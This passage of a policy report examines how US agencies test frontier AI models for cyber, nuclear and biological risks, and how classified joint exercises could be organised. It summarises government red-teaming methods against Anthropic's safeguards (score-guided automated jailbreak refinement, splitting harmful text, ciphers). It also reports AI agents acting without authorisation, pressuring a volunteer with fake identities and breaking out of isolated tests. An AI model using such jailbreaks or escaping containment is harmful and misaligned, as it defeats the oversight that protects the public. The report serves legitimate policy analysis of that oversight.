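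NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out NSM-25, so it lost its stated basis when Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. A month earlier, NIST was still describing the taskforce as active.

### What the developers agreed with Commerce

CAISI gets models to test through voluntary agreements. It signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release but did not provide for publishing the results. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the government now has more access or less.

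On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements in general terms. They allow CAISI to test models before and after release and carry out other research. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements renegotiated partnerships, which suggests that Anthropic's was still in force more than two months after Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology.

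Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers at Los Alamos might have to negotiate for such access, and it is unclear whether the NNSA had it with Claude. Anthropic says it supplied several versions of the same model, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against versions with increasingly strong defences. They could also use the unprotected version to measure what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

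Anthropic also let the government's red-teamers see the scores its safety classifiers gave their attacks. With the scores, the testers could tell whether a change had helped even when the attack still failed. They built a program that improved attacks automatically, and it turned a fairly weak jailbreak into one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. They also split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces and hid requests in ciphers. In response to one attack, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

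The two teams were in daily contact at critical times. A company is free to discuss flaws in its own filter, but the NNSA's weapons scientists could hardly have worked as openly with Anthropic.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST does not say what counts as one evaluation, so 40 could mean 40 different models or ten models tested in four fields each. It is also unclear how many of the evaluations involved classified information.

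NIST says the agreements "support testing in classified environments", meaning that a developer and CAISI have agreed in principle to allow such tests. The statement doesn't establish that any have taken place, or whose computers they would use. Since TRAINS members promised to lend their technical infrastructure, CAISI could perhaps borrow an enclave from a national laboratory or the NSA.

*US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news summary of the May agreements, says CAISI's tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list omits nuclear weapons, which fits the division of work in NSM-25. The summary also says TRAINS will evaluate the models, but NIST describes CAISI as the evaluator and TRAINS as a source of extra people and advice. NIST's account is more likely to be right, since CAISI signed the agreements.

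### How the NSA came to lead on cyber

Commerce's position weakened in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts working on cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws. Officials then began to argue about who should test such models for the government.

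Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber office had discussed putting the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI systems used by federal, state and local government. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the intelligence agencies to have early access to models with hacking skills but thought Commerce should be involved too.

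Trump settled the argument largely in the NSA's favour when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May, saying he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. The final order allows up to 30 days. White House AI adviser David Sacks, who had reportedly led opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

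### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers could share new models. The three agencies had to consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, so Commerce advises on the process but does not run it.

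For a developer that takes part, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next and can use it to strengthen their defences.
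4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many news reports say they come before public release. If a developer plans to give its model to partners on 1 November and to the public on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 2 October, 60 days before public release. The order does not make clear when the 30 days should end if a developer uses no trusted partners.

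Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government two days and still comply with the order. The 30-day limit in NSM-25 was a deadline for the tester, but Trump set no deadline for the NSA to finish its work. CAISI examined Claude Opus 4.6 in one week, so 30 days should be enough for a useful cyber test if the NSA has its computers and staff ready.

The NSA's director makes the decisive judgement, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and others, but it is not quite clear what that judgement covers. The order tells the agencies to determine the threshold and then says the director shall make "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. DiMolfetta reports that the director decides which systems meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)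 interprets the order as giving the director both tasks and criticises combining them.

A company can refuse to hand over a model, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing one. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order's text supports him, but the order attaches no penalty to the label. It also doesn't explain how the NSA would assess an unreleased model whose developer refuses access. The agency might have to wait until the model is on sale and then test it as a customer.

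The label could still make agencies more hesitant to buy a company's model, or more eager to. Trump also told CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the NSA found a model extremely dangerous, it could warn the developer and urge a delay, but it could not forbid the release under this order. But the administration has other powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was probably part of the export control dispute in which, DiMolfetta reports, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

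### The framework after the August deadline

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials discussed it with companies in staff-level meetings. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only companies taking part would receive the details.

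Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites Politico reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft of the policy and sent joint comments. They reportedly wanted to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. If every experimental version counted as a release, a developer might have to offer the government access before each test, which would slow its work considerably. It is not publicly known whether the White House accepted the request.

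At the August meetings, the White House also told developers it would leave open-weight models out of the framework. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials chose to exclude open models when they wrote the framework.

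The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone. A developer that finds a problem in a closed model can change it, add a filter or withdraw it. The developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for open models. But there are practical reasons for the exclusion. Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unlikely to join an American classified programme, and a rule that burdened only American open models would help their Chinese rivals. The NSA can also download and test any open-weight model as soon as it appears. The White House has since considered extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

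On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that his agency wanted "access to all the models" on the commercial market. His statement did not show that the framework was in operation because, as DiMolfetta points out, "access" could mean several things. The NSA could use a model through the company's own service, install it on a government system, or receive it for testing. Kosiba did not name any companies or confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model.

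Testing and use are also harder to separate at the NSA than at a weapons laboratory. Officials told the New York Times that the agency was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see whether the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If a model scores well at breaking into networks, the NSA learns that others could use it to do harm and that the agency could use it in its own work.

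CBS News reports that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September. Altman's statement that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review is the clearest public sign that a developer has used the process. However, the statement comes from the company, and neither the NSA nor the White House has published a result. Companies were already submitting models for government review before the framework existed. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were doing so and that the White House was pressing Meta to sign an agreement to join them. Officials had not yet finished the framework, so that agreement was probably closer to CAISI's agreements.

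In the latest public development, members of the administration's AI task force met on 3 December with six companies that had signed its AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies made a separate commitment to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures deal with how a company supervises its own models and don't give the NSA any new access. It is unclear from public reporting whether the NSA has completed a test under the August framework.

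### Problems a cyber benchmark has to solve

The NSA faces difficulties that the NNSA mostly avoids. A nuclear specialist can learn a lot from a model that only answers questions, but in a realistic cyber test the model has to run programs, look for flaws and try to exploit them, and it may not stay within the limits the testers set. Nextgov/FCW reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

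A classified network with no internet connection would prevent most incidents of this kind, but isolation can fail. In July an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. A similar failure on a government network could do more damage because of what is stored nearby. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems an attractive target.

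The threshold also needs regular revision. Since April, developers have regularly released models with skills similar to Mythos's. If the NSA had set its threshold at about that level, it would soon cover most new frontier models, and the label would no longer help the agency decide which models deserve the most attention. If the agency keeps raising the threshold, models that would have alarmed officials in April could escape review. Trump's instruction to "develop and maintain" the benchmark lets the agency adjust it, but outsiders won't know when it does.

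The number of covered models will also affect the workload. If, hypothetically, five developers each submitted a covered model every 60 days, the NSA would receive one every 12 days on average. If it kept each for the full 30 days, it would have two or three at any time. That seems manageable for an agency of its size, but would be harder for a smaller group of specialists from another field who wanted to examine the same models.

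### Who tests which domain

By late 2026 the work was divided among agencies, but no single published document describes how. The table combines the arrangements that are public.

| Domain | Main government tester | Published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | General legal powers and the developer's consent |
| Cyber | NSA for the classified benchmark; CAISI under its own agreements | Executive Order 14409; agreements with five developers |
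| Biological and chemical | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Agreements with five developers |
| Threats that combine domains | No agency by name; TRAINS has the widest scope | The taskforce's founding announcement |

Cyber is the only domain with both a current presidential order and a named official who decides. It also has two testers. Commerce has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, while the NSA has the classified benchmark, so a developer may have to give both the same model. The order does not indicate whether the NSA may rely on CAISI's results. In late June, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

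Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of the NSA or the NNSA. CAISI tests models in both fields, the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security can contribute through TRAINS, and several national laboratories have biologists. Developers also do much of this testing themselves. This arrangement draws on many experts, but public documents don't make clear which agency would have to act if a biological test showed something alarming.

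Executive Order 14409 could make this imbalance worse, because only a model's cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping people make a pathogen, so the government would have no claim under it to see that model early. CAISI might still receive the model under its own agreements. If a model is covered, the developer gives access to "the Federal Government", not just the NSA, so nuclear and biological specialists could in principle examine it during the same 30 days if the developer's terms of use allow this. The order mentions neither the Department of Energy nor nuclear or biological risk, but it directs the three lead agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate".

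No public document specifically assigns any body to test for threats that cross these lines. TRAINS comes closest, since its members cover all the main fields and have said they will work together. But it is a forum that CAISI convenes, and its founding announcement doesn't set a schedule for exercises or require anyone to report on combined threats.

This gap matters because separate tests can underestimate the risk of a combined attack. Suppose an attacker must break into a site's network and then steal nuclear material, with a 10% chance of success at each stage. If the two chances are independent, the whole plan has a 1% chance of success. A model that raises each chance to 20% raises the total to 4%. The NSA's testers and the nuclear specialists would each find that the model had doubled the attacker's chances at the stage they tested. Both groups might reasonably judge that increase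 tolerable, even though the model had made the complete attack four times as likely to succeed.

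## Whether a national laboratory could host a joint exercise across several domains

No US agency has publicly described a joint exercise across several domains, although members of the TRAINS Taskforce may have held one in secret. The best evidence on whether a national laboratory could host one is therefore public information about the laboratories' staff, computers and rules.

A joint exercise would let officials compare a model's effects across domains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group wants a weapon of mass harm and has not decided between a nuclear and a biological one. A model raises the group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% on the nuclear route and from 1% to 2% on the biological route. In separate tests, the nuclear specialists would report the more alarming change, because the model tripled the chance of success in their field and only doubled it in biology. But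 the group would still be almost seven times as likely to succeed with the biological weapon, which an official could see only with both sets of results.

### What the exercise needs

The host would need one model instance, specialists from each domain, a referee allowed to see every answer, a shared record, and a network isolated from the internet.

Using one model instance means that all the specialists test the same version, with the same settings, safeguards and tools. If the biologists questioned a model that never refused while the nuclear specialists used the public version, their combined results would not describe any real attacker. The specialists must still hold separate conversations to protect secrets, because a model can repeat anything in its current conversation. A cyber specialist who joined a weapons scientist's conversation could read Restricted Data. Ordinary use does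 not change a model's weights, so a new conversation starts without the secrets from earlier ones. Fine-tuning on classified files does change the weights, so the testers would then have to treat the model itself as classified.

The specialists would work in cells, one for each domain. The referee would write the scenario, pass results between the cells and judge the whole plan. If the cyber cell got into a simulated network, for instance, the referee would tell the other cells what the attackers could now use. The shared record would contain every prompt and answer in order, so the referee could trace which answer made a later step possible. This record may be classified at a higher level than its parts, because officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new.

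### What the laboratories already have

The strongest argument for a national laboratory is its staff. Los Alamos has weapons scientists and the biologists who ran the insulin study with OpenAI. Livermore has weapons scientists and biologists too, and it has worked with the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office on testing AI models. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes their Mjölnir platform, where utilities, equipment suppliers and researchers can upload models and attack them. The platform is meant for the energy sector, and it measures how easily someone can manipulate a model or make it leak information, not whether the model could help an attacker. But it is a precedent for a weapons laboratory helping other organisations test their models in a comparable way.

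Los Alamos has also shown that many people can share one installation. OpenAI's agreement for Venado allowed up to 15,000 national laboratory scientists to use its models there, according to the Albuquerque Journal. An exercise might need only a few dozen users, but it would have to control much more carefully who could read whose conversations.

The host could use the cloud that the NNSA authorised in June 2026 for Secret Restricted Data. According to the NNSA, the cloud supports engineering, simulation and data analysis, and gives sites that design and produce weapons access to shared tools "while maintaining boundaries". The announcement does not mention testing models from outside companies, but a nuclear cell could plausibly work there if none of its material was classified above Secret. The agency's sites can also share documents on an older system, a Secret-level Microsoft cloud with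 Office 365 that a Sandia team built for classified collaboration across the NNSA complex (Sandia Lab News, 2025).

Using an existing cloud would also save time. Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, told an industry audience that the government can no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years, FedScoop reports. He argued that technology built in isolation is out of date by the time it is finished. A computer system built for a single exercise could also be outdated when it is finished.

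One reason to use a laboratory is that a classified network would help to contain agents like those that reached real systems in tests during 2026. But the NNSA's cloud links many sites, so an agent that escaped its test environment there might get close to the agency's most sensitive files. The cyber cell would be safer on its own small network, with simulated targets and no link to the cloud. The host would then have to run two identical copies of the model instead of one, and someone would have to carry the cyber results across by hand.

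### What the three laboratories had to agree on

Moving a model between organisations can require a formal agreement even when they belong to the same agency. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore used federated learning to build a shared language model called Chandler. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data and shared only the updated weights. The software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back to the laboratories for the next round of training.

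The laboratories could share these weights because executives from all three had signed a memorandum of understanding on managing the data and transferring the weights. The agreement was a sensible precaution, since a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them later. The researchers still plan to work on preventing this. The article does not say that the prototype used classified data, although an NNSA official said the agency would need to train models on such data in future.

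A joint exercise would involve more parties than Chandler did. The developer owns the weights, and an agency such as the NSA would bring its own security rules. But a commercial model that the laboratories had not trained would contain none of their data, so most of the risk in moving it would fall on the developer. Once the parties had agreed on terms, they could reuse those terms for the next model.

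The physical transfer would also be awkward, as OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos suggests. Equipment connected to a classified computer normally has to stay under classified controls, so a developer could not take back the drive holding its model's weights after the exercise and would have to trust the laboratory to guard or destroy them.

The cells could avoid some of the sharing by borrowing an idea from federated learning. Each cell would put its secret questions to an identical copy of the model at its own site and send only the scores to a central office. The office could then compare fields, as long as every cell scored in the same way. But the cells could not run a scenario in which the cyber cell's success changes what the nuclear cell asks next, because nobody would see the whole sequence. Each additional copy would also need guards and computer memory. Sandia National Laboratories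 (2026) gives about 130 gigabytes for the weights of one copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that is probably much smaller than the leading proprietary ones.

### Who would pay for the biologists

In December 2025 Congress made it harder for the NNSA to pay for an exercise outside its own field. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025), the agency may fund AI research, AI programmes and related computers only for its nuclear security missions. Lawyers could argue that testing another organisation's model is neither AI research nor a programme to manage the use of AI. If the limit does apply, the NNSA could clearly fund the nuclear cell, and it might be able to fund a cyber cell if the scenario's target were a nuclear site, but a biological cell would be much harder to justify.

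The law does let the NNSA use its resources, including those of the weapons laboratories, to support national security AI programmes elsewhere. This support must not impair the laboratories' nuclear work, and the outside body must pay the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities. CAISI or the National Institutes of Health might therefore pay for Los Alamos biologists to work on the exercise. But the exception covers support for an "enduring" programme, so a single exercise might not qualify unless it was part of a longer programme.

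The exception also refers only to support for bodies outside the Department of Energy. Read literally, it could make it easier for the NNSA to help the NSA than to help the department's own science offices. This limits the advantage of having weapons scientists and biologists in one department. NSM-25's pilot project for chemical and biological testing might have provided a sponsor, but no published order now requires that project.

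### Clearing the participants

Each cell would start with people who hold different clearances. The weapons scientists would have Q clearances. An NSA specialist would more likely have a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that only approved people may read, and only in approved rooms. A biologist who works on open science may have no clearance.

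Adding a second clearance should be quicker than granting a first one, because the Department of Energy could probably rely on the background check that the NSA specialist has already passed. The department would still have to grant access to Restricted Data and agree that the specialist needed it.

The developer's engineers would take longer to clear. A first clearance at this level usually takes months and can take more than a year, because investigators have to look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and past. An engineer who applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could still have been waiting when it released Opus 4.8 in late May. But the clearance would also be useful for later models, so a developer that expected regular exercises could keep a small cleared team.

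The exercise could hardly run without such people, because someone has to install the model, repair it when it fails and explain odd behaviour. Keeping the answers from them would be difficult, because whoever administers a computer system can usually open its logs.

Foreign nationals face a greater obstacle. US agencies normally grant clearances only to citizens. In exceptional cases they can give a foreigner limited access, but not to Top Secret information or Restricted Data, though the government shares some nuclear secrets with close allies such as Britain under separate agreements. Many researchers at American AI companies are not citizens, so the person who best knows how to get good work out of a model may have to stay outside. That person could write instructions for a cleared colleague, but if the colleague was less experienced and failed to get a dangerous answer, the referee would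 not know whether the model or the operator was responsible.

The officials responsible for each set of secrets would also have to agree that the referee needed to know them. The NNSA might be willing to tell the referee that an answer was dangerous, but not to explain why.

### The example, cell by cell

No agency has published access rules for such an exercise. The table below applies the general rules to the group choosing between a nuclear and a biological weapon.

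| Role | Who writes the question | Who may read the answer | Clearance | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cell | A weapons scientist or NNSA specialist | People who need to know about that part of weapons work | Q | A room and enclave approved for Restricted Data |
| Biological cell | A laboratory biologist, with an intelligence analyst if the question draws on a foreign programme | The whole team if everything is open science; otherwise people with access to that intelligence | None for open science; otherwise probably Top Secret with SCI access | An ordinary office, or a room approved for SCI |
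| Cyber cell | An NSA specialist | People the NSA has admitted to its classified testing | Probably Top Secret with SCI access | A room approved for SCI, with a closed network |
| Referee | Writes the scenario that connects the cells | Reads all the answers | Q and Top Secret, with SCI access for both biology and cyber | A room approved for both Restricted Data and SCI |

Few people are likely to meet all the requirements for a referee. The Department of Energy's intelligence office is probably the best place to look, because its staff deal with both nuclear secrets and intelligence. But even someone there with the right clearances might not have access to the NSA's cyber tests.

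If no referee holds all three accesses, nobody can judge the combined result. Two partly cleared referees would not solve the problem. If one could read the nuclear and cyber answers and the other the biological and cyber answers, each could judge one of the group's two routes, but neither could compare the two.

The cells could instead send a less secret summary to an official without full access, but summaries can lose so much information that the official cannot tell a remote threat from a serious one. Suppose each cell reports the attackers' chance of success only as low (below 10%), medium (10% to 50%) or high (above 50%). If the cyber and nuclear stages are both medium and independent, the chance that the whole plan succeeds could be anywhere from 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. It could be as high as 50% if attackers who succeed at the first stage are also more likely to succeed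 at the second, perhaps because both depend on the same skill.

### Four ways to organise it

The simplest arrangement in principle is to run the whole exercise at the highest classification level, with every specialist holding every clearance and sharing one room and one record. A biologist could then point out a flaw in the nuclear cell's reasoning as soon as it came up. But the need-to-know rule is meant to prevent such general access, and officials would in effect have to waive it for dozens of people. The host would probably choose from people who were already cleared and so miss some of the best virologists and hackers. It would also need computers approved for Top Secret Restricted Data, which the NNSA's new cloud is not. The developer might learn very little, since officials would have to review the record before releasing any of it.

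With separate cells and a few fully cleared referees, most participants would need only the clearance for their own field. This fits the way agencies already divide the work. The main drawback is the time the referees would need. If each of three cells produced 100 answers a day and each answer took four minutes to read, the referees would have 20 hours of reading a day. Three referees could split the reading, but then none of them would see every answer. The cells could pass on only the answers that advanced the attackers' plan, but they might leave out one whose importance was clear only to someone who knew another field.

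A referee with access to every field will also not be an expert in all of them. Someone who works on weapons could easily miss what is alarming about an answer on biology. The host could reduce this risk by choosing referees from different fields and having them read the same important answers.

A third option is to use unclassified stand-in tasks, as Los Alamos did with the insulin gene, and keep only the scoring secret. The developer's staff could run the tasks on ordinary computers, and foreign nationals could take part. Cleared scientists would then decide what success at each task meant for a real weapon. Suitable tasks would be especially hard to find for nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not easily spot a bad choice, because the reasons for choosing a task might be secret.

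Secret scoring can leak information too, but the host can limit this by releasing less detail. If the developer received a pass or fail mark for each of 300 tasks, the marks could convey up to 300 bits of information, one for each yes-or-no result. A single total has only 301 possible values, from 0 to 300, so it conveys at most log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2 bits. The total would reveal far less about what weapons scientists consider important, but would be much less useful to an engineer trying to fix the model.

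An open exercise followed by secret review would be the quickest to arrange. Specialists without clearances would question the model on an unclassified system, and cleared reviewers would read the transcripts afterwards. The host could invite many more people, including foreign experts. But these testers might never ask the most important questions, because they would not know what people in a weapons programme have learned. The reviewers could follow up on a worrying answer only if they also had the model in an enclave. And if the model produced anything that met the definition of Restricted Data, the transcript would already be on an unclassified system.

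| Design | Who needs clearance | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the highest level | Everyone, for every field | Long waits and a Top Secret enclave | Too few good testers, and little that the developer may read |
| Separate cells with a few referees | Cells for their own field, referees for all | Referees' time and several secure rooms | Nobody reads everything, or a referee misjudges an unfamiliar field |
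| Stand-in tasks with classified scoring | People who choose and score the tasks | Finding tasks that resemble the real work | Scores that say little about real weapons |
| Open exercise with secret review | Reviewers | Reading transcripts and dealing with leaks | Testers miss the important questions, or secrets appear on open computers |

All four designs need someone with access to all three fields if the government wants a combined judgement. Separate cells seem the most realistic choice for a laboratory, because they require few new clearances and still let specialists use their classified knowledge. Stand-in tasks could reduce the cells' work. If a model helped people substantially with only five of 40 tasks, the cells could concentrate on those five. But a badly chosen task might show no benefit, and the cells would then never examine the step it represented.

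### Bills that would put testing at the Department of Energy

Congress could remove some of these obstacles by giving the department a testing programme and the power to demand models. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and bills, describes a now-defunct bill that included AI risk evaluation and $2.4 billion a year for five years for the department's AI work.

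The broadest recent proposal is U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of "standardized and classified testing" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Anyone who refused, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

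The bill would suit a joint exercise well in some ways. It covers weapons threats, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that escape human control in one programme under one official. The Secretary could demand model weights without the developer's consent. The bill would require red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers and, "to the extent feasible", classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations.

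The bill does not require specialists from different fields to test a model together or speed up their security clearances. Ninety days would probably be too short to clear new staff for the programme. The bill also would not stop a developer that took part and supplied what the Secretary requested from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests. The results would mainly inform the developer and Congress, which would receive a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and annual updates.

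The ATOMIC Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced on 27 July 2026, is narrower. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) would have the NNSA establish the programme through the Secretary of Energy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) says it would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that a developer could also qualify by using a very large amount of computing power for training. Congress would get a first report within a year, and this programme too would last seven years.

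According to KSL, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data and a foreign adversary interfering with the systems that control nuclear weapons or facilities. The programme could therefore combine nuclear and some cyber testing, and the NNSA could probably pay for both as part of its nuclear mission. The published descriptions of the bill do not mention biology, so a full joint exercise would still need another sponsor.

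Neither bill appears to have reached a vote. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold one, citing incidents in which AI agents had broken into public systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats then won majorities in both chambers and will take over in January 2027. Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

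Other proposals would give the main role to someone else. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations check developers' work. One of its two main authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to stop a model. The reported risks that could justify such a request are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control; nuclear weapons are not among them.

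The sponsors of the ATOMIC Act and Don Beyer, a Democrat, released an outline of a broader bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties, outside checks on developers and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The announcement does not name an agency to do the testing, and the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

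Senator Maria Cantwell may have more influence over the outcome than any of these sponsors. She is the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and she could chair the committee from January. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants NIST to set safety standards, with continuous testing by the government and outside groups. An aide suggested that nuclear and biological tests might need national security experts, while outside testers might be better at checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Under that division, the weapons specialists could work together, but a scenario involving both a weapon and an escaping agent would still be split between two groups.

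## What secrecy hides and who can check the results

The table shows what is public about each testing arrangement. It includes two rows for contrast. Scientists use OpenAI's o3 on Venado rather than testing it for danger. The evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a government tester can publish.

| Case | Model version | Date | Task | Pass mark | Result | Consequence for release |
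|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA pilot with Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 to February 2025 | Seek help with nuclear weapons | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Later NNSA tests of Claude | Apparently includes Claude Opus 4.6 | Until at least February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological risk; no details | Not public | Not public | Not public; Anthropic released Opus 4.6 |
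| Nuclear classifier | Version not public | 2025 | Sort more than 300 made-up prompts | Not public | Caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, no false alarms | Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic |
| Los Alamos biology study | ChatGPT o1 | Published December 2025 | Make bacteria produce proinsulin | None for the model | Confirmed for 3 of 5 people with o1, 2 of 5 without | None known |
| OpenAI models on Venado | o3 | August 2025 | Research use | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
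| CAISI test with Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | One week, by February 2026 | Hundreds of cyber challenges | Not public | Unknown flaws in other organisations' software | None known; Anthropic released the model |
| CAISI's 40 or more evaluations | No public list | August 2024 to May 2026 | Several fields | Not public | Mostly not public | Not public |
| NSA framework | Astra, by OpenAI's account | By September 2026 | Cyber benchmark | Classified | Not public | Not public |
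| CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber tests | None known | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models | None known |

The two scores in the last row are from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The detailed results all come from tests with harmless bacteria, made-up prompts or a foreign company's model.

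The column for pass marks is the emptiest. Anthropic publishes general thresholds for its own safety levels, but no government tester has disclosed how much help from a model would be too much. The last column is nearly as empty. Anthropic changed its safeguards after CAISI attacked them, but there is no public evidence in these cases that a developer delayed a model because of a government result. The closest case is GPT-5.6. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators said OpenAI had limited public access to the model after discussions with the Trump administration, but it does not link the decision to a test.

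### Why testers keep their questions secret

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon would also help a person who wants to build one, because the questions show which steps specialists consider hard and the marking guide contains answers. Such people may well exist, since CBS News reports that Anthropic said in September it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

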